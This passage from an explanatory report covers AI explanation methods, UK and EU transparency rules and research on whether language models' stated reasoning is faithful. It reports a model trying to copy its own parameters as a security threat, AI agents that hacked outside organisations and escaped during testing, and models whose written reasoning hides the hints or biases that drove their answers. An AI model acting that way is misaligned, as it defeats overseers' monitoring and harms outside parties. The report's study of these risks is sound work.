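DiCE gets the lowest possible mark for stability because its counterfactuals change from one run to the next. A bank that ran it twice might give the same woman different advice each time. Its overall score is still only 0.13 below SHAP's because averaging hides the low mark, as it does in Novack's scorecard, even though stability is the property that matters most to someone with a two-year plan. The lowest mark is 1 and the formula divides marks by five, so a method that completely lacks a property still earns 0.2 for it.

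SHAP's 4 out of 5 for stability also looks generous. The stated reason is that its results are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but Sovrano and colleagues define stability as similar cases getting similar explanations. In one of the heart-disease models, a random forest, the SHAP values for age had opposite signs for patients of almost the same age. SHAP is also less helpful to an applicant who wants to know what to do, since a list of contributions doesn't include a target to reach.

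The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the ranking stayed the same. They did not vary the marks from 1 to 5, which are more open to dispute. They describe the results as indicators for choosing a method, not as proof of compliance. The assessment is more useful as a list of properties to ask about than as a ranking, because the behaviour of SHAP or DiCE depends so much on the model it explains.

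### What people do with explanations

The loan example depends on applicants reading more into a counterfactual than it contains. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit-card limit. The applicant had a score of 31, and one question was what he could change to reach 50. All nine understood that he had to make the changes in the counterfactual together. Seven also believed that the inputs to be changed were the most important reasons for his current score, which doesn't follow from the counterfactual. Only one assumed monotonicity, meaning that a change would keep having the same effect if he took it further. This is rather weak support for the idea that applicants make that assumption, though nine interviews are too few to show how common a belief is.

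Showing people more explanations didn't reliably correct their mistakes. They tended to keep the explanation they liked best and treat the others as confirmation. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first points out why an explanation cannot answer a question and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. This is encouraging for explanation cards, which use a similar idea, but the study tested feature attributions and curves showing the effect of one input, not counterfactuals.

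Bank employees, too, may use explanations when they decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 people acted as lenders and each decided eight loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw an explanation: a SHAP chart, a set of DiCE counterfactuals, a rule or a set of similar cases. Cau and Spano chose the applications so that the AI was wrong on three of the eight, to see whether people would follow it anyway.

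No kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly. SHAP (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came closest, but the study had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because it tested several hypotheses. A follow-up analysis suggests, on the usual reading of its coefficients, that counterfactuals helped people reject the AI's wrong predictions and made almost no difference when the AI was right. This effect would be very useful if confirmed, but the analysis was exploratory, and the participants had little experience of lending and found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts.

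Explanations in fluent prose seem riskier. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model, and most also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not make people more accurate (p = 0.44), but they did make people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, so this is firmer evidence than the follow-up analysis of the loan study.

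A third experiment is a little more favourable to explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations may therefore improve results if the AI is usually right, simply because people follow it more. A bank that relies on its staff to catch the model's mistakes needs explanations that help them overrule wrong advice, and only the loan study gives any hint of that effect.

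### A failure without an attacker

The woman's second refusal involves no attack. The bank runs the model it tested, her data are correct, and the letter she received was true. The theorem about uninformative explanations applies equally to a well-meaning bank, although a dishonest one could also choose a misleading explanation on purpose. Security testers would find nothing wrong when she returns at 34, because the model would give her the score it was built to give.

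One kind of security evidence could have helped her. Testers sometimes check whether an attacker can reverse a decision by making small changes to an input. If they established a range of inputs around the counterfactual in which the decision stays the same, they would rule out such reversals within that range, and she would know how far she could depart from the advice. But testers looking for attackers have no particular reason to examine an application that nobody has submitted yet. The bank would have to ask them to test the application it recommended, over a range wide enough to include her being two years older and earning more.

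## The UK's public register of government algorithms

The UK government publishes descriptions of its algorithms that anyone can read, unlike the bank's letter in the loan example, which went to one applicant and concerned one decision. The descriptions follow a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government introduced in November 2021. A public body fills in the template for each tool, and the finished record appears on a register on GOV.UK. In February 2024 the government made records compulsory for its own departments, through government policy rather than an Act of Parliament.

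### Which tools need a record

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) makes the standard mandatory for every government department, and for agencies and other arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. For councils and the rest of the public sector, records are only recommended. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies, are exempt.

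A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect. A tool has significant influence if it "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" the process, so one that only sorts or scores cases for an official can qualify. This test is much broader than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. A process has public effect if it affects members of the public, for example their rights, finances or eligibility for a benefit. The decisions must concern particular people, organisations or groups, so a model that forecasts total demand for a service is normally out of scope.

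Whether a tool needs a record depends more on its use than on its technology. A department doesn't need a record for text-recognition software that it uses to digitise an archive, but it does if it uses the same software to read handwritten application forms, because the software may misread some people's handwriting and harm their applications.

Microsoft Copilot needs no record when civil servants use it to summarise internal meetings, but a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation does need one. A general chatbot is harder to classify when a caseworker uses it to summarise one claimant's file. It would "meaningfully assist" a decision, but a department could easily overlook it when listing its tools.

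The duty to publish a record starts when a tool reaches its pilot or beta phase and continues once it is in full use. When a department retires a tool, it must update the record. Departments don't have to publish anything during design, when outside criticism would be easiest to act on. This spares them from writing about tools that never get built, but the public may first hear of a tool when it is already processing real applications.

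### What goes into a record

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides a record into two tiers. Tier 1 describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2 is mainly for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. It covers who owns and supplied the tool, why the department wanted it, what it replaced, how staff use its output and how people can appeal. It then covers the technical design, the data, the impact assessments and the risks. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the standard, says in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) that since May 2025 the template has separated the data used to develop a model from the data it processes in operation.

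The guidance includes an invented example, a council tool that allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. Under appeals, the council explains that parents have two weeks to object, that officers will handle the appeal, and that it will probably succeed only if the tool misapplied the admissions criteria. Under risks, the council admits that estimated travel times may be wrong and explains that families can look up their own estimates before they apply. The record is useful because it tells parents what to check and when.

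A central team reviews each record before publication, but only to check that the language is accessible and the fields are complete. According to the guidance, this "is not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", so a department could publish an excellent record of a tool that works very badly. The standard sets no tests for tools to pass, though even MPs can miss this. At a hearing in January 2026, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, asked whether new systems are scrutinised to see if they pass "the ATRS tests" (*Government use of data analytics*, hearing transcript, 2026).

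### One record, field by field

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that each request is fraudulent. In December 2025 it published a record of this model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

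| Fields | What DWP published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Description, benefits, previous process | The model finds risky requests before DWP pays them; previously, every claimant had to attend an appointment first | Purpose |
| Owner and supplier | The head of DWP's risk and intelligence service; no outside supplier | Responsibility |
| Human review | An employee decides each flagged request without knowing that the model flagged it | Human role |
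| Required training | "N/A" | Human role |
| Appeals | Claimants can appeal "as standard" | Appeal |
| Frequency and scale of use | Withheld | Effects |
| System inputs and outputs | Claim data go in; a probability of fraud comes out | Data |
| System architecture; model name, version and architecture; datasets | All five withheld | Technical design, partly security |
| Development data (nine fields) | Eight withheld; the other links to a fairness assessment | Data, with one field on access and storage (security) |
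| Operational data (five fields) | Source given; one link to the fairness assessment; three withheld | Data, with one field on access and storage (security) |
| Performance | About three times as effective as random selection | Effects |
| Impact assessments and risks | "Minimal concerns" of discrimination or harm | Effects |

The most interesting disclosure is that DWP mixes the requests its model flags with a randomly chosen control group and does not show employees the risk score. In the experiments on AI advice, people often followed a prediction even when it was wrong. Hiding the score prevents employees from deferring to it, and is probably a better safeguard than showing it with an explanation.

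Other fields are less reliable. Under appeals, DWP writes that there is no automated decision-making and that a human makes all payment decisions. But under performance, it compares flagged requests with those that are "approved automatically". The two statements are consistent only if approving a payment doesn't count as a decision. The discrepancy makes no difference to someone whose request an employee refused, but a review that covers only language and completeness could easily miss it.

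"Three times as effective" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which the record omits. If employees found fraud in 4 of every 100 requests chosen at random, they would find it in 12 of every 100 that the model flags, and the other 88 would be legitimate. The measure has another weakness. DWP's fairness assessment, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct whenever an employee then refuses the payment, so the model appears more accurate when an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant.

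DWP reports that legitimate claimants whom the model flags wait a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. That is reassuring about the typical case, but the median does not show how long the longest waits are. Long waits matter because people ask for advances when they need money soon.

The fairness assessment is far more informative than the phrase "minimal concerns" in the record. DWP tested for only one of the nine characteristics protected by UK equality law, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It therefore has no figures for race, sex or disability as the law defines them. The model flagged requests from the older age groups more often than requests from people aged 35 to 44, but the older groups' flags were less likely to end in a refusal. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and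 planned to retrain it.

It also found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees refused the same share of flagged requests in both groups. Suppose the model scores 1,000 requests from each group and flags 100 from non-UK nationals and 50 from UK nationals, and employees refuse half of each. The flags are equally reliable for both groups, but 50 legitimate non-UK claimants are checked, compared with 25 from the UK. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the reliability of the flags matters more than the number of legitimate claimants checked. DWP treated the disparity as another reason to retrain the model.

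None of this appears in the record. DWP writes that it retrains the model if an assessment finds disparities, but doesn't mention that its July assessment had found some. It also uses the same reassuring paragraph for impact assessments and risks, and names no specific risk.

### Security as a reason to publish less

DWP withheld 17 fields, each with the note "Withheld under FOI Act - S31". Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information whose release could harm law enforcement, including the detection of crime. The *Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* borrows its exemptions from this Act through a thought experiment. A department imagines that it has written a complete internal record and that a member of the public has requested it:

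- If it would release the whole record, it publishes the whole record.
- If it would release only part, it removes the sensitive material or makes it less specific.
- If it could not even confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. The policy expects this to be rare.

The policy usually recommends giving less detail rather than leaving a field out, for example by describing the type of data without naming the sources. If a department has to omit a whole field, it should mark the field as exempt and give a general reason. One of the policy's two examples is just "National security". In the other, the department explains that it weighed the public interest and that details of the datasets could help people evade the tool.

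DWP did give less detail in one place, describing the model's inputs only as "claim characteristics". This is sensible, since a fraudster who knew which characteristics raised the score could lie about them. But the 17 omissions were probably not all necessary. DWP withheld the "data modality", meaning whether the data are text, images or something else. The council in the guidance answers "tabular", which would be of little use to a fraudster. DWP also withheld the model's name, although it is also the record's title, and the scale of use, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch puts at around one million people in a year.

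The field on whether the development data are complete and representative is a harder case. A fraudster might benefit from learning that the data include few examples of a particular kind of fraud. But an outsider would also look here to learn why the model performs worse for older claimants. DWP could have described the range of ages in the data without mentioning kinds of fraud, but it used a security exemption for the entire field.

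The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance gives less support to secrecy as a protection against hacking. It calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and argues that if the facts in a record put a tool at risk, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. It still suggests omitting some architectural details, and giving a team's email address instead of a person's to make targeted phishing harder.

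Fraud checks work partly by being unpredictable. An engineer can repair a software flaw that a record reveals, but the department may have to replace a fraud check once claimants know what it looks for. Mark Cheeseman, the head of the Public Sector Fraud Authority, told the Public Accounts Committee that disclosing every check would give criminals a "guidebook". He especially opposed revealing which checks the government had decided not to make. OWASP's AI Exchange similarly advises discretion.

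The policy gives commercial secrecy less protection. It states that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the register, and that companies selling algorithms to public bodies should accept the disclosure. It advises departments to make this clear when they invite bids.

The weakest part of the arrangement is that each department decides for itself what to withhold under the exemptions. Emran Mian, the top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for the register, confirmed this to MPs. Under the CJEU's ruling, by contrast, D&B must leave that decision to an authority or court. Nobody can appeal against an omission from the register itself. People can file a freedom-of-information request for the missing fields and complain to the regulator if it is refused, but this may take a long time. According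 to Big Brother Watch, DWP went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

### Late and missing records

DWP had been using the model since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, so its record appeared roughly three years later and 22 months after records became compulsory. Big Brother Watch had already accused DWP of refusing to meet its obligations to publish details of its algorithms.

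Other departments were slow too. In March 2024 the register held seven records, and only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reported. GDS counted 59 records in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the total at 125 by April 2026. The newest official figure is "over 130", from the government's reply to the Public Accounts Committee in May 2026 (HM Treasury, *Treasury Minutes*). Ministers have sometimes given outdated figures. In November 2025, a written answer to Parliament gave the total as "over 36", although GDS had counted 59 six months earlier (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*).

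These totals are hard to judge because nobody outside government knows how many records there should be. They also count very different tools equally, such as the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer and DWP's fraud model. The Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports the committee's finding that in February 2026 only 11 records mentioned fraud. If a tool has no record, the public cannot tell whether the department is late in publishing one, considers the tool out of scope, or is keeping its existence secret.

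The government's publication target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it left out arm's-length bodies. The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all their "currently identified" tools, and that this gives it "a full picture" of central government's use of algorithms. But a few weeks after the deadline, Mian told MPs that the list was incomplete, though he was fairly confident that it included most tools. He also described the work as never-ending, since departments keep adding and retiring tools.

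In March 2026 the committee recommended that DSIT ensure all government bodies comply, and that it maximise transparency "without assisting fraudsters". The government agreed and marked the recommendation as implemented, but in the same reply it called compliance "an ongoing effort".

In March 2024 a group of civil society organisations, academics, lawyers and unions asked ministers to make the requirement a legal duty by adding it to a data protection bill then before Parliament (Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024)). That November the government argued that legislation was unnecessary because departments were making faster progress. The number of records then rose sharply, which supports the government's case. A legal duty would still prevent departments from treating deadlines as optional, as DWP appears to have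 done.

### Whether the register increases trust

One aim of the register is to increase public trust. The Government Digital Service (GDS) says that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase people's understanding of the government's algorithms and their trust in how the government uses them. Its summary gives no results and describes the method as an analysis of published records. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear and complete, but GDS would also have to ask people to find out whether the records change their trust.

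*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, an earlier study by BritainThinks for the government, found that members of the public liked the idea of a central register and expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks concluded that a register could slightly increase understanding and trust, but was unlikely to have a substantial effect because few people would know to look for it. It thought signs, letters and local announcements would do more.

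Trust is also a questionable measure of success. If a record shows that a model is wrong about older people unusually often, readers should trust that model less. Since the public expects experts to read the records on its behalf, a better measure might be how many faults outsiders find by reading them and how many of those faults departments fix.

### What a record cannot tell a claimant

Suppose a 58-year-old woman claims Universal Credit and asks for an advance to pay her rent. DWP delays the payment, and an employee then refuses it. She can learn from the record that a model scores such requests, that a person should have made the decision, that she can appeal or apply again, and that the refusal does not automatically end her claim for Universal Credit itself. This is useful information she might not otherwise have had.

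But she cannot find out whether the model flagged her. One of DWP's other fraud checks might have done so, or she might have been in the random control group. DWP deliberately keeps this information from its reviewers to guard against bias. As a result, the employee may be able to tell her why he refused the request, but not why it was sent to him.

She also cannot see whether the model used correct data about her, which details raised her score, or what evidence would have changed the result. The fairness assessment shows that the model's flags are less reliable for people her age. That gives her reason to suspect a mistake, but no evidence of one in her case.

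Filling in all 17 withheld fields would not solve this, because the same record applies to everyone who asks for an advance, and DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. She needs an individual explanation, but that could not replace the record. Even an accurate letter about her own request would not reveal that the model flags older people too often, which researchers can discover only from information about many claimants.

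Ministers have tended to answer questions about individual explanations by pointing to the register. In November 2024 an MP asked about requiring public bodies to tell people how and why they had reached a decision with the help of AI. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government by describing progress with the records and the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions. Neither would give this claimant her reasons. The records are not about individuals, and DWP would argue that the safeguards don't apply because an employee made the decision. A year later, Murray also cited the recording standard in reply to a question about how public bodies can explain AI decisions to citizens when a company owns the model.

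The invented school-places tool suggests how a register and individual explanations could work together. The software writes a brief explanation of each child's allocation and shows the case officer how different factors contributed to it. The public record doesn't contain these explanations, and the guidance doesn't say whether parents receive them. But a parent who read the record would know that an explanation existed and could ask the council for it.

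## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

An organisation can only disclose what it knows about a tool, and many tools now rely on a model that another company trained. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse company's hiring software built its email writer on a language model from a large AI developer. The supplier didn't choose the training data and can't inspect it. The developer's disclosures therefore partly determine what the supplier can tell the warehouse company, and what the company can tell the rejected applicant.

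The EU AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

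A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Who receives the documentation

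The transparency chapter contains a single commitment, which is to document each model and keep the documentation up to date. A developer must have the documents ready when it puts the model on the EU market, and must keep old versions for ten years after that date. It can use a ready-made template, the *Model Documentation Form*, in which each field is marked for one or more of three recipients. These are the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and companies that build on the model. These are some of the main fields:

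| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
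| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for addressing bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training steps, and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Companies that build on the model should receive the information meant for them without asking. The AI Office is entitled to the most information, but it and the other authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and be limited to what is strictly necessary.

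The supplier of the hiring software would learn what the model is for and how to connect to it. It would have to ask how the developer dealt with bias in the training data, although bias matters more in hiring than in most other uses. Developers commit to supplying further information that a company needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, but they can protect trade secrets. Even the AI Office might learn little about bias, because the relevant field covers methods "if any" and has a recommended length of 200 words.

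The form also has no field for the model's accuracy or how it tends to fail. A model card normally includes both, and the UK's register has fields for performance and risks. The safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to document their test results, but a company building on a smaller model has to ask for such results or run its own tests.

Developers must publish contact details through which the AI Office and other companies can request documents, but Oliver and Bommasani only encourage them to "consider whether" they can disclose some of their documentation to the public. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation commitment unless their models pose systemic risk.

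### What the security commitments protect

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The AI Act presumes that a model is that capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most companies that train a general-purpose model will never reach that level.

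The security commitments protect the model's parameters, unless the developer has released them. Anyone who copied these numbers could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers must state which attackers they intend to withstand. One category is an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Another is insiders, including employees, spies and the model itself, if it tries to copy its own parameters out of the company.

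The listed controls include keeping a register of every device that stores the parameters, encrypting the parameters with at least 256-bit security, and checking at least every six months who has access. A developer can replace a listed control if it justifies the alternative. An appendix called "Security assurance" covers the evidence that the controls work: independent security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and tests of employees' integrity. This closely follows the usual security sequence of asset, threat, control and evidence. The transparency chapter has nothing comparable. It requires developers to check the quality of their documents, but doesn't include a test of whether a supplier could understand a model from them.

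Developers report all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include the system prompt, the results of relevant tests, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

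The safety and security chapter therefore requires more disclosure than the transparency chapter, including to the public. Developers must publish a summary of the Model Report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they can remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The code still focuses on large-scale danger. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Discrimination is listed only as an example to consider when looking for further risks, so a developer could conclude that biased hiring advice is not a systemic risk and stop examining it.

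### Who signed, and what the AI Office has asked

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was listed separately because it had still signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

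A company on the list of signatories may not have agreed to the security commitments. Developers without a systemic-risk model can choose whether to sign the chapter that contains them, and the list doesn't show what they chose. The AI Office also accepted in 2025 that signatories might need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model for testing and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The AI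 Office has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data (Euractiv's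 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. The case will show how useful the reporting duties are when something goes wrong before release.

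Apart from copyright, the subjects that Virkkunen has named all concern safety and security. That is understandable after a summer of AI break-ins, but the documentation for other companies has had less attention. The AI Office has now opened a channel for those companies to complain about a developer's technical documentation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The supplier of the hiring software could use this channel if the developer ignored its questions about bias. The rejected applicant could use a separate tool for public complaints, but he would first need to know which model was involved.

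### What companies publish

The code leaves developers to decide most of what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is an attempt to measure what developers disclose in practice. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose AI model".) Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the work on the code's transparency chapter, is also one of the researchers behind the index.

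The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how the company built the model (including data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. It can prepare a report for the researchers and publish facts it had not previously released.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

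The average could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative, since the same indicators applied to both. It also matches their choices about the code, because IBM signed the transparency chapter and xAI didn't. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it too and scored in the middle. A developer can keep every commitment in the chapter and publish almost nothing, so there is no particular reason to expect signing to raise its score.

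EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open AI models, argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that many of the first edition's indicators suited commercial products better than openly released research models, and that companies could raise their scores without becoming more transparent in any useful way. Any index that counts disclosures has this problem to some extent. Describing the training data counts as much as describing the distribution channels, although an outside researcher would learn far more from the first.

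Like the documentation form, the index measures facts about models. The warehouse applicant could read a perfect score sheet for the model that wrote his rejection email and still not know why the email cited his management experience as the reason. The form has a "decision rationale" field, but it covers the developer's decisions during training. The code's rules on serious incidents come closest to answering his question. After a serious incident, the developer must analyse which outputs contributed to the harm and what led the model to produce them, including the inputs. A discriminatory rejection might qualify, because a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, but the developer would send its analysis to the authorities rather than to the applicant.

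### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Users can ask a language model why it gave an answer. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to be a better explanation because the model writes it before committing to an answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), measures explanation accuracy by testing whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

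Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Suppose a model first chooses C, then chooses A when told that a professor thinks the answer is A. The hint probably changed its answer, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. The researchers used six kinds of hint, some of which placed the answer in the question's hidden data or in a message suggesting that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. They corrected the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

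When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints involving questionable behaviour, such as using unauthorised information, the figures were 20% and 29%. Reasoning that omitted the hint often contained an elaborate argument for the hinted answer. For both models, it was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

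Training a model to get more answers right on reasoning tasks made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

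These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a good objection to the design in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), arguing that a model can follow a simple hint without any reasoning and so has nothing to write down. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them, the written reasoning almost always showed them doing so. Reasoning text may therefore record difficult steps fairly reliably, but not simple influences.

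Unfair influences on hiring decisions are often simple. A name or the mention of a women's college can change how a model rates a CV without any calculation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models choose whom to interview from CVs that differed in signs of race and gender. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this, even when they had inferred race or gender from a detail as indirect as the college a candidate attended.

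An employer could read a model's stated reasoning for a thousand rejections and find nothing wrong, even if the model is biased. A fairness test like the one the ICO suggests, with the names and colleges on the CVs changed, could still reveal the bias because it doesn't rely on that reasoning.

### What a model's internal workings can add

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model directly. Karvonen and Marks used this approach to reduce the bias they had found. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised those patterns while the models read CVs. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. This is better evidence of why the models were biased than a written explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed the outcome.

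*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, gives an unusually clear example of a model describing a different method from the one it used. The researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an approximate copy built from components that are easier to interpret. They traced which components affected an answer, then tested their findings by suppressing some of those components in the original model.

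When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of components estimated the sum to be in the low to middle nineties. Another calculated the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from human writing and the actual method from practice.

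Few organisations could use such methods to explain a rejection. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of expert work. The traces describe an approximate copy of the model, which leaves out part of what the original computes. For now, the methods are better suited to investigating a suspected problem, such as bias in a widely used model, than to explaining thousands of individual rejections.

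Limited access to the model is a further obstacle. Karvonen and Marks could neutralise the patterns only in models whose parameters were publicly available. The supplier of the hiring software can't do the same, because it sends text to the developer's model and gets only text back. Under the code's safety and security chapter, people who evaluate a model for systemic risks should get access to its internal activity where appropriate, but the developer must consider the risk this access poses to the model's security. Companies that build on the model have no equivalent right, even if they want to investigate why it rejected an applicant.

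## When explanations help an attacker

Developers restrict access to a model's internal workings partly to stop people copying the model, though an explanation reveals something about those workings. OWASP advises minimising details that could help attackers, but doesn't estimate how much attackers could learn from an explanation. For the simplest models, anyone can work out how much an explanation reveals.

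Suppose a lender uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. With three inputs, the formula might be:

score = 50 − 8 × (late payments) + 3 × (years in job) − 0.5 × (debts as % of income)

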